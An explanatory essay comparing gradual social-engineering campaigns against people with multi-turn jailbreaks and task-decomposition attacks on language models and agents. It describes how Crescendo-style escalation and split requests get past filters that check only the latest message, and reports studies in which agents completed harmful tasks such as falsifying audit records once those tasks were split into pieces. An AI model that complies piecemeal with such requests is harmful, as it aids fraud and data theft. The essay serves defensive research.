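# Gradual persuasion in social engineering and in multi-turn attacks on language models

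## Gradual campaigns against people and against language models

Social engineering is deceiving people into giving information or access. Social engineers often work up to a damaging request through several small, harmless ones. Attackers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do much the same over a conversation. Two invented cases show the similarity.

A man calls the branch office of an insurance company on Monday to ask about its opening hours. On Tuesday he calls again, says he works at another branch, and asks who handles motor claims. On Wednesday he asks what the staff call the number at the top of a customer's file. On Thursday he asks for almost nothing, but thanks the clerk for her help and grumbles with her about the computer system. On Friday he asks her for a customer's record, and she reads it out. If he had asked for the record on Monday,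 she would have asked who he was.

The second case takes ten minutes. A user asks a chatbot about the history of a type of fraud, and the model answers much as an encyclopedia would. The user follows up on part of that reply, then on part of the next, and each question gets a little closer to how the fraud is committed. The last message asks for something a fraudster could use, and the model complies, although it would have refused the same request in a fresh conversation.

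From the outside, the clerk and the model seem to have failed in the same way. Each had a rule against the final request, and almost everything they granted before it was fine to grant.

### Terms

The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, gives several definitions of *social engineering*. The shorter ones mention only tricking someone into revealing information, which would cover a single lie told to a stranger. A longer one adds that the attacker works "by associating with the individual to gain confidence and trust", which describes a gradual campaign more closely.

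His claim to work at another branch is a pretext, the false identity or story under which a social engineer makes a request. The grumbling on Thursday builds rapport, the ease and goodwill that grow between two parties through contact, even if neither has asked for anything. The pretext gives the clerk a reason to help, and rapport makes her less inclined to check whether it is true.

A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets a language model to produce what it was trained to refuse. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, describe the aim as narrowing the gap between what a model can do and what it will do. A turn is one user message and the model's reply. A multi-turn escalation is an attack that moves from harmless to harmful requests over several turns. The context is all the text the model reads when it writes its next reply, including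 its own earlier replies.

### What the model reads and what the filter reads

The clerk remembers Thursday's call on Friday, if imperfectly, but a language model keeps no such memory and rereads the whole conversation before each reply. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on Claude, explains that the interface is stateless by default, so the developer's program has to send the full history with every request. (A trial option lets Anthropic store the conversation so that the developer doesn't have to resend it.) According to the guide, the developer can also write earlier replies that Claude never gave, and the model has only the text it receives as a record of what was said.

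Many services run a separate monitor alongside the answering model to flag or block misuse. Depending on its design, the monitor may read far less of the conversation than the model does. According to AWS's *Concepts*, part of the documentation for Amazon's content filter, developers can submit either a single message or a whole exchange for checking. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI systems that use tools, has an optional setting that checks only the latest user message, which is meant to improve performance and lower cost in long conversations, according to its documentation. Sometimes the restriction seems unintended. *Guardrail plugins only evaluate the last message*, an issue report for the open-source web publishing system Drupal, describes two filters that receive the full chat history but inspect only its final entry. These documents show that such filters exist, but not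 how common they are.

A filter of this kind is an isolated check, a defence that judges each request without regard to earlier ones. It is poorly suited to the fraud case. If the user's last message only refers to something in an earlier reply, that message may contain nothing harmful for the filter to detect, even though the model has the whole conversation as context.

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a systematic review of multi-turn jailbreaks, sort monitors by whether they examine the current turn, one whole session, or several linked sessions. They conclude that safety mechanisms that examine only single turns are "structurally insufficient", because the intent of some attacks is apparent only across a whole session, and that of others only across several. The conclusion is plausible, but their experiments cover only attacks within a single conversation. For attacks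 spread over parallel or separate conversations, they argue only from the structure of the attack.

### Two rates

Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate, the share of harmful goals for which a judge accepts the response as meeting the goal. The judge, often another language model, only scores responses and plays no part in protecting the service. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Foot In The Door*, tested 60 malicious questions on eight models. When they asked the questions directly, no model's rate was above 15 percent, but their gradual method averaged 83.9 percent. GPT-4 judged the replies, and a harmful answer counted as a success even if it included a warning. The models dated from around 2023, so the figure is a poor guide to today's models.

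Success rates from different studies are hard to compare. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, declines to compare published figures for multi-turn attacks because the studies use different goals, turn limits, model versions, judges and stopping rules. A stopping rule can affect the rate a great deal, since an attacker who may start over after a refusal will succeed more often against the same model than one who may not.

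Defences also have a false-positive rate, the share of harmless conversations or requests that they wrongly flag. Even when this rate is low, most alarms can be false. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day and a hundred of them are attacks. A monitor that catches all hundred and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest raises about 10,100 alarms, of which 99 percent are false. The rate also depends on whether it is measured per message or per conversation. If a filter wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one message in about 18 percent of harmless twenty-message conversations.

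### Three ways for an isolated check to fail

Over one week a householder mentions the dates of her holiday to a window cleaner, tells a delivery driver that the people next door are away until September, and tells a passer-by that her dog always stays with her sister in the summer. A burglar would learn little from any one of these answers, but from all three he would know that the house will be empty and that nobody is likely to notice him. This is harm in combination, which a set of requests makes possible though no single request does. The householder needed to consider her answers together, since each was reasonable on its own and thinking harder about any one of them would not have helped her much.

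In shifted judgement, earlier exchanges change how someone judges the same request. For example, a man agrees to feed his neighbour's cat for a weekend, then to water her plants, and by August he agrees to look after her dog for three weeks. He would have refused if she had asked him in June. His answer changed even though the dog is just as much work and the earlier favours gave his neighbour no new leverage over him.

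Another method is plain persistence, which relies on making many attempts that each have a small chance of success. A seventeen-year-old with his brother's identity card tries a different shop every evening until a cashier fails to look closely. Each cashier is new to him, so no goodwill builds up, and he learns nothing from one shop that helps him in the next. If each cashier lets him through with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* cashiers does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Even if each cashier stops him 98 percent of the time, he has a 64 percent chance of getting through at least once in fifty shops.

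One way to tell these apart is to give the final request to a fresh judge, identical to the original except that it has seen none of the earlier exchanges. If the attack works through harm in combination, the fresh judge also grants the request, and is right to do so given what it can see. If it works through shifted judgement, the fresh judge refuses the request that the original granted. If it works through repeated tries, both judges refuse nearly every time, and the attacker relies on the exceptions.

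The test can also distinguish between tactics within a single campaign. In the insurance case, knowing the staff's term for the file number would help the caller with a clerk he had never spoken to, because it makes him sound like a colleague, but grumbling about computers helps him only with the clerk who grumbled back.

Shifted judgement does not quite fit the idea of an isolated check, because a filter that reads only the latest message has no earlier exchanges to sway it. The clerk's employer can tell her to treat each call on its merits, but she still remembers Thursday. The answering model is closer to her position than to the filter's, since the earlier turns are in its context even if it has been trained to weigh each request by itself.

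Real campaigns rarely fit only one kind. *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, later updated with Canadian, Australian and British partners, describes a criminal group that targets large companies and their help desks. Its members often work over several calls. They find out how the help desk resets a password, then collect the details of one particular employee, and then ask for the reset. That looks mostly like harm in combination. The same group has also sent employees login prompts again and again until someone pressed "Accept". This looks like repeated tries, but the trade name, "MFA fatigue" (MFA is multi-factor authentication, the second step of a login), suggests that the prompts wear the employee down, making them more likely to accept the fortieth than the first. The advisory doesn't settle which it was, though the difference might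 matter to a defender choosing between limiting the number of prompts and training staff better.

### Where the comparison comes from

*The Art of Deception* (Mitnick and Simon, 2002) is the best-known account of the human side. In it, Kevin Mitnick, a hacker who had served time in federal prison, set out how social engineers work. Two of its themes have lasted. The first is that a caller can sound believable by using information that an employee, in Mitnick's words, "treats as innocuous, when it isn't". The second is trust. Mitnick and Simon argue that the more ordinary the contact seems, the less suspicion it arouses. In the terms above, the book describes harm in combination and something close to shifted judgement, which Mitnick and Simon had no particular reason to separate. The book is also weak evidence of real events. An early review called most of it "a series of fictional episodes",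 and its stories are better read as illustrations.

In February 2024, Wang and colleagues explained jailbreaks of language models through the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people who have agreed to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one. They proposed that a model, like a person, tends to stay consistent with what it has already agreed to. In April, Russinovich and colleagues likened their attack, Crescendo, to the same effect. They presented it as a new class of multi-turn jailbreak, which somewhat overstates its novelty, since their own review of earlier work lists other methods that spread an attack over several turns. Crescendo differed from those methods by relying on harmless-looking messages and on the model's own replies.

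The comparison has since become standard. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for multi-turn attacks, mentions the psychological reading in its survey of the field. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) cites Mitnick and Simon alongside the multi-turn jailbreaks. It studies AI agents that act through software tools and measures damage in money lost instead of harmful text. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) argues that a detector has to reason over the dialogue history, because a single prompt cannot show an intent that the attacker has split across turns.

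The popular comparison began as an analogy, and the early results do not test it very well. A high success rate shows that a gradual attack works, but not that it works because the model stayed consistent with its earlier answers. Both 2024 papers also let the attacker continue after a refusal. Russinovich and colleagues allowed up to four attempts per task when they ran the attack by hand, and Wang and colleagues broke a refused question into smaller ones. Some of their success may come from these repeated tries. In *Crescendo*, Russinovich and Salem (2025) add that their automated attack is not effective against systems that keep no conversation history. This would be true if the earlier messages shifted the model's judgement, but also if the last message made no sense without them.

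If the clerk and the model share one weakness, a century of experience with confidence tricks should apply to chatbots, and one well-chosen defence might stop most gradual attacks on both. If there are several weaknesses that only look alike, a defence could fix one completely and leave the others unchanged.

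## Harmless requests that add up to a breach

Harm in combination is the easiest of the three weaknesses to define, because the definition doesn't depend on psychology. In the notation of *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026), an attacker splits a harmful goal *h* into requests *q*₁ to *q*ₖ. Together the requests achieve *h*, but no single *q*ᵢ does. For the burglar in the holiday example, *k* is three and *h* is knowing that he can break in unnoticed.

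Whether a request achieves *h* depends on what the attacker already has. A burglar who has heard about the neighbours and the dog needs only the holiday dates. The definition therefore has to measure each request against what the attacker had before *q*₁. Someone who hears only the question about dates can't tell whether it is the first question or the last.

A request can also look suspicious without achieving *h*. Half a password is useless without the other half, but a clerk should still be alarmed if a caller asks for it. The requests that get past a check that judges each one in isolation are those that honest people also make.

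No threshold works for such requests. Suppose a filter scores each request from 0 to 1 for how dangerous it looks and blocks everything above a threshold, and an attack consists of four requests that score 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. A threshold of 0.4 lets all four through. A threshold of 0.25 blocks the last one and stops the attack, but it also blocks everyone else who asks that question. If a thousand honest people ask it for every attacker, the filter wrongly blocks a thousand people for each attacker it stops. A better scoring method doesn't help, because the attacker and the honest people send the same words and so get the same score. They differ in their other requests, which the filter doesn't read.

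### Four calls to a phone company

Mitnick and Simon illustrate this structure with a story that may or may not have happened as told. An employment agency wants to lure engineers away from a mobile phone company. Its recruiter can't ask the switchboard for everyone with five years' experience, so she tries to get the company's internal directory.

She starts with the receptionist, introduces herself as Didi Sands, and asks for the number of the transportation department, then real estate, then accounts receivable, which is in Texas. Giving out numbers is a receptionist's job. Didi also asks which of two buildings the receptionist is in, and naming both makes her sound like a colleague. The transportation line is busy and she gets nothing from it, but the other two numbers give her people to call.

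Didi reaches Peggy in accounts receivable and says she needs a cost centre for a form. This is the code the company uses to charge expenses to a department. Peggy tells her to ask the budget analyst, but Didi stays on the line and asks how many digits the code has. Peggy asks which of two groups she belongs to, and Didi, who has heard of neither, picks one. Peggy then reads out a code for headquarters. Didi can now charge expenses to a real department, though the code gives no access to buildings or confidential information, and a colleague filling in a form would have an obvious use for it.

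Next she calls the real estate department and pretends to have dialled a wrong number. She says she has lost her directory and asks who could send her a new one. The man points her to the company's internal website, but she says she prefers paper, so he looks up the number for publications. From this small favour she learns whom to ask for a directory.

Didi tells Bart, in publications, that a new consultant needs a printed directory. He asks for a requisition form. She says that she has run out of forms and is in a hurry, so he fills one in for her. She gives him Peggy's code to cover the copy and the postage. The consultant's address is a rented mailbox. The directory arrives there a few days later and lists who works for whom, as well as names and numbers.

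Every call also produced some goodwill, but Didi couldn't use it in the next one. Peggy's friendliness was no help with Bart, who had never spoken to either of them. Didi carried only information from call to call, in the form of some phone numbers and a code. The result of the fresh-judge test is unusually clear here because everyone she called was already a fresh judge.

Within a call, goodwill mattered more. Mitnick and Simon write that Didi got Peggy's help by staying on the line with someone willing to be helpful, and in their account Bart agrees "with a little too much enthusiasm". The form was an obstacle, and Didi used charm to get past it. A stricter clerk would have stopped her even though she had the code.

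The code also differs from what the burglar learned because its value depended on how Bart responded to it, while the burglar puts his information together at home and needs nobody to act on it. Bart could have stopped Didi without knowing about her earlier calls, for instance by ringing the department whose code she gave. His check failed more because he took knowledge of a code as a sign that the caller worked there than because he considered her call in isolation. Mitnick and Simon warn that a caller's knowledge of procedures, jargon and internal codes doesn't prove who the caller is.

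### Steps and ploys in published attacks

*Development of Methodical Social Engineering Taxonomy Project* (Laribee, 2006), from the US Naval Postgraduate School, presents two general models of how social engineers work. In the attack model, the attacker researches the target, chooses a technique and obtains one item of information. If that item isn't the goal, it becomes research for the next round. Laribee calls the model recursive because the attacker repeats the same procedure, with more information each time.

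The trust model describes what happens between attacker and victim within most of those rounds. Whether the victim believes the attacker depends partly on how readily the victim trusts people in general. It also depends on the impression the attacker makes, which Laribee divides into apparent good intentions, reputation, present position and appearance. The third factor is the situation, including how much the attacker asks for and whether the victim knows its value. Didi's calls fit this account well. She carried information from one round to the next but had to win trust again each time, which the information made easier.

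Laribee then coded the stories in Mitnick and Simon's book and found 45 deceptive steps in 24 attacks. Of these steps, 23 yielded internal information such as contact details or procedures, and eight yielded identification such as passwords or employee numbers. Only three yielded trust, although 16 steps used friendliness as a ploy. By this coding, attackers are often friendly but seldom make a call only to build trust for later.

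The coding involves a good deal of judgement. One of the three steps coded as "trust" is a call in which a private investigator learns a piece of banking jargon, so the call gains information at least as much as trust. Laribee also defines the ploy "ignorance" as an attacker pretending not to know something, but applies it to a victim who doesn't realise how valuable a code is.

Thirteen of the 24 attacks have only one coded step. So many attacks are not gradual, even in the classic book on social engineering, though the codes probably understate the number of steps. The investigator's attack, for example, has two coded steps, but Mitnick and Simon describe three calls. Mouton (2016) complains more broadly that documented attacks leave out some steps and phases. For example, Mitnick and Simon never explain how Didi knows the names of two company buildings before her first call.

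In a larger study, *On the anatomy of social engineering attacks* (2018), Bullée, Montoya and colleagues took 74 scenarios from four books by social engineers and split each into steps, with one interaction between attacker and target per step. They looked for six principles of persuasion and found authority considerably more often than any other. Steps that used a single principle were more common than steps that combined several.

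Laribee's results look different. She coded an average of about 2.6 ploys per step, and conformity, ignorance and friendliness all ranked above authority. The two studies may still largely agree about the attacks, since Laribee had thirteen ploys to choose from, and a longer list gives a coder more to find. Neither ranking is very reliable, partly because both studies use social engineers' own published stories, which are more likely to feature a clever success than a dull failure.

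*How social engineers use persuasion principles during vishing attacks*, by Jones, Armstrong and colleagues, draws on different material, 86 real phone attacks found in articles and videos. Authority was again among the most common principles, together with distraction and social proof, which Laribee calls conformity. Commitment, which the paper groups with reciprocation and consistency, did not appear in a majority of the attacks. This is some evidence, though not strong evidence, against the idea that phone fraud relies mainly on small commitments, because a published recording may capture only the last of several calls.

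### Splitting questions for a language model

The equivalent attack on language models is decomposition, in which an attacker splits a harmful task into parts that each look harmless. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker with access to two models, a strong one that refuses harmful requests and a weak one that refuses nothing but lacks the knowledge to do the task. The weak model breaks the task into harmless-looking questions, the strong model answers them without ever receiving the original question, and the weak model assembles the answers.

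An attack like this matters only if the strong model helps the attacker. Brown and colleagues measure that help as *misuse uplift*, the share of harmful tasks the attacker completes with the strong model minus the share the weak model completes alone. Many existing tests can't measure it, some because a weak model can already answer their questions, and others because strong models answer them without objection, so the attacker has no reason to split them up.

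Brown and colleagues therefore built a new set of questions, called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite questions from an existing test of hazardous knowledge to make them more dangerous. They kept a question only if several strong models agreed on the answer, a safety-trained Claude model refused it, and weak models usually got it wrong. Of 4,800 candidates, this left 50 biology questions, along with some on cybersecurity. The answer key is what the strong models agreed on, so a mistake they share would count as correct.

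The results below show the percentage of the 50 biology questions answered correctly, with at most twelve calls to the strong model per question. The questions are multiple-choice, so part of every score may come from lucky guesses.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Crescendo | Best of three single-turn jailbreaks | Better of two decomposition attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 13.0 | 18.7 | 50.6 |
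| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 20.7 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 53.3 | 56.7 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 86.0 | 88.7 | 82.0 |

Brown and colleagues conclude that decomposition is most effective against the safest models. GPT-5 is by far the clearest example. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused almost as consistently, but the best ordinary jailbreak worked just as well against it as decomposition did. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered most of the questions anyway, and decomposition worked slightly less well on it than jailbreaking.

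In a control experiment, Brown and colleagues split questions that the strong model was willing to answer whole, and accuracy fell. This rules out the explanation that splitting improves results simply by giving the attacker several answers to work with. Splitting helps the attacker only if the model would refuse the direct question.

However, the models did not treat all the pieces as harmless. GPT-5 answered 48.3 percent of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42.0 percent. Judging each question alone therefore blocked a good part of the attack, though the attacker often succeeded with the answers it received. By the strict definition, these are imperfect examples of harm in combination, and an attacker who split the questions more skilfully would presumably get further.

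Brown and colleagues measured detectors by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful message above a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC covers every possible threshold, so changing the threshold can't raise it. Random guessing gets 0.5, as would any single-message detector if attackers sent exactly what honest users send. Llama Guard 3, a filter model from Meta, scored 0.60 on the pieces of split questions and 0.71 on jailbreaks. After training on examples of the same attacks, it scored 0.76 and 0.89. The pieces were therefore somewhat detectable, but less so than jailbreaks, even after this training.

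The harmless messages in this test were also pieces of biology questions, but from the set that models answer freely. This makes an attacker harder to pick out than in ordinary traffic about recipes and homework.

Brown and colleagues improved detection by giving a model up to 30 of each user's most suspicious messages to judge as a group. With the larger of two judging models, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86, but with the smaller one it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. A model gains little from seeing the messages together if it can't infer their combined purpose. Attackers can also hide their questions among harmless ones, which considerably increased false alarms even with this method. The method also assumes that the provider can trace every message to one user.

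### Splitting tasks for an agent

Somebody still has to use a chatbot's answers, but an agent, a language model that can operate software, may carry out the harmful task itself. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested this in *Hidden in Plain Sight* with DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks such as falsifying audit records, tampering with invoices and stealing data.

They required each task to be harmful as a whole, to take several interdependent steps that are each harmless alone, and to be too hard for a weak model without safeguards. To check the difficulty, they gave the whole tasks to a small Llama model with its refusals removed. It didn't refuse any of the tasks, but it failed to complete them all.

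Making each step harmless took the most work. Kothamasu and colleagues built the tasks from a catalogue of 335 neutral actions, but a neutral action such as adding a row to a database can become harmful once the details are filled in, for example if the row is backdated and goes into an audit log. They had another model, GPT-4o, split each task into three to nine subtasks so that no single instruction contained both the action and the details that made it harmful. In some cases GPT-4o put the harmful instruction in an ordinary-looking file and referred to the file later, which is closer to hiding a harmful request than to dividing one.

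Three filter models, given each subtask on its own, classified about 97 percent of them as harmless. The average task has six subtasks, so if the flags were independent, a given filter would flag at least one subtask in about 17 percent of tasks (1 − 0.97⁶ ≈ 0.17).

Kothamasu and colleagues gave each of seven agents the tasks both whole and split into subtasks. They cleared the conversation between subtasks, as though each came from a different account, so only the changes to files and databases carried over. This also rules out shifted judgement as an explanation, because the agents handled each subtask with no memory of the others.

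Six of the agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88.3 to 96.4 percent of the whole tasks but only 5.5 to 16.6 percent of the split ones. They fully completed at most 2.8 percent of the whole tasks, compared with 42.7 to 68.3 percent of the split ones. When they failed a split task, it was usually because they made a mistake. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, but Kothamasu and colleagues attribute this to overthinking, so it doesn't show that the larger models judge harm better.

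The seventh agent, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused only 23.8 percent of the whole tasks, yet its success rate rose from 15.7 to 32.0 percent when the tasks came in pieces. Some of that gain may have come from easier instructions rather than fewer refusals. Brown and colleagues found that splitting exam questions made models that didn't refuse less accurate, but the effect could well be different for long office tasks. Running harmless tasks both whole and split would show how much of the rise in success comes from easier instructions, though the fall in refusals would stand whatever the result.

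Attackers also split tasks outside the laboratory, though some known cases fit the definition only in part. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that used Claude Code, its programming agent. According to Kothamasu and colleagues' summary, the attackers broke a complex cyberattack into phases and subtasks and ran them over multiple interactions. Splitting the work isn't enough to make this harm in combination, because some stages of a break-in, such as stealing passwords, are harmful on their own. An agent that carries out those stages has either failed to recognise the harm or accepted a false reason for doing them.

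Brown and colleagues cite the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Read together, the questions might have revealed his plan, but the answers probably didn't make the attack possible, since he could have looked them up elsewhere.

Brown and colleagues' other example better illustrates how harmless requests can add up to a breach. People applying for remote jobs under false identities used language models for cover letters and interview answers. Honest applicants also ask for all of these things, so even one fraudulent applicant's complete history might look ordinary. Brown and colleagues conclude that the provider needed to compare many users' conversations to recognise the scheme.

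### Hard cases

The definition ignores intent, so it also covers people who mean no harm. A student writing a dissertation on bank fraud might ask a chatbot how banks check a new customer's identity, which documents they accept, how they detect forgeries and how long an investigation takes. Together, the answers may amount to a reasonably good guide to opening an account in a false name. If they do, her questions count as harm in combination, even though she will never commit fraud.

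A condition about bad intent would not help a defender exclude a student who sends the full set of questions for a dissertation, because the defender sees only the questions. If such students far outnumber fraudsters, even a monitor that recognises the set perfectly will list mostly students. The list is still useful because it narrows millions of users to a small number. But blocking everyone on it, as the defence that Brown and colleagues tested would do, is harsh on the students. Evidence that a set of requests could do harm more easily justifies reviewing a user's activity than banning the user.

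An attack split among several people still fits the definition, but it needs a very different defence. The receptionist, Peggy, Bart and the man in real estate all worked for one company, but each took only one call, so none of them had earlier requests to remember. Somebody would have had to pool what they knew. Mitnick and Simon suggest logging sensitive disclosures to outsiders, which would help, but an employee who takes the caller for a colleague has no reason to write anything down. With language models, the attacker can use several accounts or several companies' models, and then there may be no single provider with enough pieces to recognise the goal.

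The definition is hardest to apply when the last request is harmful in itself. In another of Mitnick and Simon's stories, a private investigator wants to know where a client's husband has moved the couple's money. He asks a bank clerk whether the number that banks quote to a credit-checking company is called a "Merchant ID", and she confirms it. He then calls another branch, claims to be from the credit-checking company, and gets the number by hiding the question in a customer survey. Finally, he calls the credit-checking company, pretending to be from the bank, and quotes the number. He is told the husband's record, including where the husband has recently applied for an account.

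The last request achieves *h* by itself if someone grants it. Reading a man's financial record to a stranger is a breach whatever came before, so strictly speaking this isn't harm in combination. The earlier calls helped the investigator pass as someone entitled to the record. The clerk at the credit-checking company in effect had a rule against telling strangers, and he applied it by asking for a number that the investigator had already obtained.

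Mitnick and Simon think the slip by the clerk who confirmed the jargon "would be almost impossible to protect against", because everyone in banking knows the term. They are harder on the clerk who gave out the number, which they say works like a password. They think she should have called the credit-checking company back on a phone number the bank already had, although they admit that busy people rarely do. To get this right, she only needed to know what the number she gave out was for, not that there were other calls.

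A disguise explains why someone would grant a request that is harmful in itself, but not every attacker has one. In the invented fraud conversation, the user never claimed to be anyone in particular, and the model had refused the same final request in a fresh conversation. The insurance clerk had heard a pretext, but had also had a week of pleasant calls. If the judge can see that the last request is harmful, and the attacker has gained nothing that makes it look legitimate, the combined earlier answers can't explain why the judge granted it. Either the earlier exchanges made the judge more willing to agree, or the attacker was lucky.

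## How small requests and familiarity change what people agree to

Social psychologists have run a version of the fresh-judge test on people since 1966. They randomly divide people into two groups, make a small request of one, and later make the same large request of both. The people who hear only the large request are the fresh judges, and the foot-in-the-door effect is the difference in how often the two groups agree to it.

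### Soap and road signs

Dolinski (2016), a Polish psychologist who has run many such experiments, describes the first two in *Techniques of Social Influence*. In the first, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser telephoned American housewives and asked them to let several men into their homes to list and classify all their household products. Of the women who heard only this request, 22 percent agreed. Of those who had answered a few questions about their soap in a call a few days earlier, 53 percent agreed.

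This result alone doesn't show that the first favour mattered. The women in the soap group had also spoken to the caller before, and people are more willing to let someone in if they have some idea who it is. Freedman and Fraser therefore added two more groups. They told one about the consumer organisation and asked for nothing, and 28 percent of these women later agreed to the visit. They asked the other group to answer the soap questions but, once the women had said yes, told them the interview would take place another time. In that group, 33 percent later agreed to the visit. Neither figure was significantly higher than 22 percent.

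So it wasn't enough for a woman to have heard of the organisation. However, the soap group had a different kind of conversation as well as granting a favour. They answered the caller's questions, while the women who were only told about the organisation mostly listened. The control therefore rules out name recognition, but it may not rule out the slightly warmer acquaintance that comes from talking to someone. Each group also had only 36 women, so the difference between 53 and 28 percent is nine women.

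In the second experiment, the large request was to put up a big sign in the front garden asking drivers to take care. Two weeks earlier, Freedman and Fraser had asked four of the five groups for something much smaller.

| First request | Agreed to the big sign (%) | People in group |
|---|---|---|
| Display a small sign about safe driving | 76.0 | 25 |
| Sign a petition about safe driving | 47.8 | 23 |
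| Display a small sign about keeping California beautiful | 47.6 | 21 |
| Sign a petition about keeping California beautiful | 47.4 | 19 |
| None | 16.7 | 24 |

A different person, who appeared unconnected to the first, made the second request. Householders who had signed a petition about litter for one stranger were more likely to let another block their view of the street. Rapport with the first stranger can't explain this, because he didn't make the second request. But this experiment had no group that received a visit without a request, so it can't separate the effect of the favour from the effect of the visit. Each experiment has the control that the other lacks, so together they make a good case that the favour increased agreement, provided the same thing caused both results.

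Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*, a post on a blog for psychology teachers, raises a doubt about who the percentages include. Freedman and Fraser counted everyone they had approached, even people who refused the first request. Teachers usually say the experiment measured people who said yes twice, which isn't quite right. Still, counting everyone was the right choice for a fair comparison. If Freedman and Fraser had dropped the people who refused, the remaining members of the four groups would have been more agreeable than the control group from the start, and the effect would have looked larger than it was.

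### Rival explanations

Freedman and Fraser thought the first favour changes how people see themselves. A man who signs a petition begins to think of himself as someone who supports good causes, and the next request fits that view. Daryl Bem later developed this idea into self-perception theory, which holds that people partly learn their own attitudes by observing what they do. When they see no outside reason for an action, they conclude that they must have wanted to do it. The theory predicts that the effect will last for days and carry over to new requesters, but will disappear if people had an obvious outside reason for granting the first request, such as payment.

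A related explanation is that people want to be consistent. They may remember what they did last time and dislike doing the opposite, even if their view of themselves hasn't changed. If so, the effect should be strongest in people who care about consistency, and a promise should have some effect even if the person never has to keep it. The result for women who agreed to answer questions about soap but never got to do so doesn't fit this explanation well, though the difference between them and the women who did answer was only seven people.

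If people say yes again because they liked the first contact, the effect should occur only when the same person makes both requests, and probably only before the good feeling fades. The second experiment is evidence against liking as the whole explanation, but liking could still add to the effect when one person makes every request.

The role of obligation is less clear because it can work in either direction. People feel that they should return favours, so obligation helps a persuader who gives first and asks afterwards. In a foot-in-the-door experiment, however, the target has done the favour, and if anything the requester owes her something. Obligation should then make her less likely to agree to a second request from the same person, since she has already done her share.

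Several experiments have tested self-perception by giving people an outside reason for the first favour. In one that Dolinski describes, Zuckerman, Lazzaro and Waldgeir telephoned people and asked them to take part in a five-minute discussion of pedestrian safety, offering half of them $1.50. Two days later, another caller asked for a 25-minute interview about household products. Of the people who had taken part unpaid, 64.3 percent agreed, compared with 33.3 percent of those who had been offered money and 45 percent of a control group.

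In a similar experiment by Uranowitz, a man in a supermarket asked women to watch his shopping bag while he looked for either a lost wallet or a lost dollar bill. A second experimenter then dropped a parcel in front of them. Of the women who had helped when he had lost a dollar, 80 percent told her she had dropped it, compared with 45 percent of those who had helped when he had lost a wallet and 35 percent of those nobody had asked for help. A lost wallet is such a good reason to help that a woman learns little about herself by helping.

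These results fit self-perception well, and liking can't easily explain them, since the second requester was a stranger each time. But they don't separate self-perception from a wish for consistency, because a woman who took part for money hasn't shown any particular willingness to help and so has nothing to stay consistent with.

In *To comply or not comply*, a 1975 field experiment, Snyder and Cunningham tested how refusing a first request, as well as agreeing to one, affects the response to a second. They asked some people to answer eight questions by telephone, which almost anyone would do, and others to answer fifty, which almost nobody would. They then asked both groups to answer thirty. If people learn about themselves from what they do, agreeing to the first request should make them more willing to agree to the second, and refusing it should make them less willing. The results went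 in the predicted directions.

Measuring what people thought of themselves cast doubt on the self-perception explanation. Dillard (1990) asked people to address envelopes for an environmental organisation. Afterwards, those who did so had more favourable attitudes to the environment and were more willing to spend hours building a hiking trail. However, he measured attitudes and willingness in different people, so he couldn't tell whether the two changes went together. Gorassini and Olson (1995) measured both in the same people. After a small favour, people on average rated themselves as more altruistic and agreed more often to a long experiment. But the increase in agreement came from people whose view of themselves hadn't changed, while those who now saw themselves as more altruistic were no more likely to agree than the control group.

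This is probably the most damaging result for the theory, though a questionnaire about altruism may not measure the relevant change. Someone could come to see himself as a person who cares about road safety, or who doesn't make a fuss, without feeling more altruistic.

Dolinski (2009) adds a simpler objection, which he considers a serious challenge to the usual explanation. In the two weeks between the small sign and the big one, people hear dozens of other requests and refuse some of them. If every answer changed how they saw themselves, their self-image would keep shifting, and one favour for a stranger would soon make no difference. In his later book, Dolinski suggests that people grant small requests automatically and don't reflect on them until a harder one arrives. This explanation doesn't require a lasting change in self-image, but people would still have to remember the small sign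 two weeks later.

The consistency account has its own evidence. Cialdini, Trost and Newsom (1995) used a questionnaire to measure how much people wanted to be consistent, and later asked them to fill in a 50-item survey. Among high scorers, 66 percent agreed if they had first answered three quick questions, compared with 50 percent if they hadn't. Among low scorers, the figures were 68 and 71 percent, so the small request made no difference. This fits the consistency account, but the evidence is weak, because with about fifty people in each high-scoring group, a 16-point difference would arise by chance about one time in ten. The small request also raised agreement among high scorers only to about the same level as among low scorers.

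Burger and Guadagno (2003), in *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure*, asked students to sign a letter about helping the homeless and phoned them days later about a food drive. The foot-in-the-door effect appeared only in students with a clear and stable idea of who they were. This is a little surprising if self-perception causes the effect, because Bem thought people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour mainly when they have little else to go on. It makes more sense if people with a clear picture of themselves try harder to act consistently with it.

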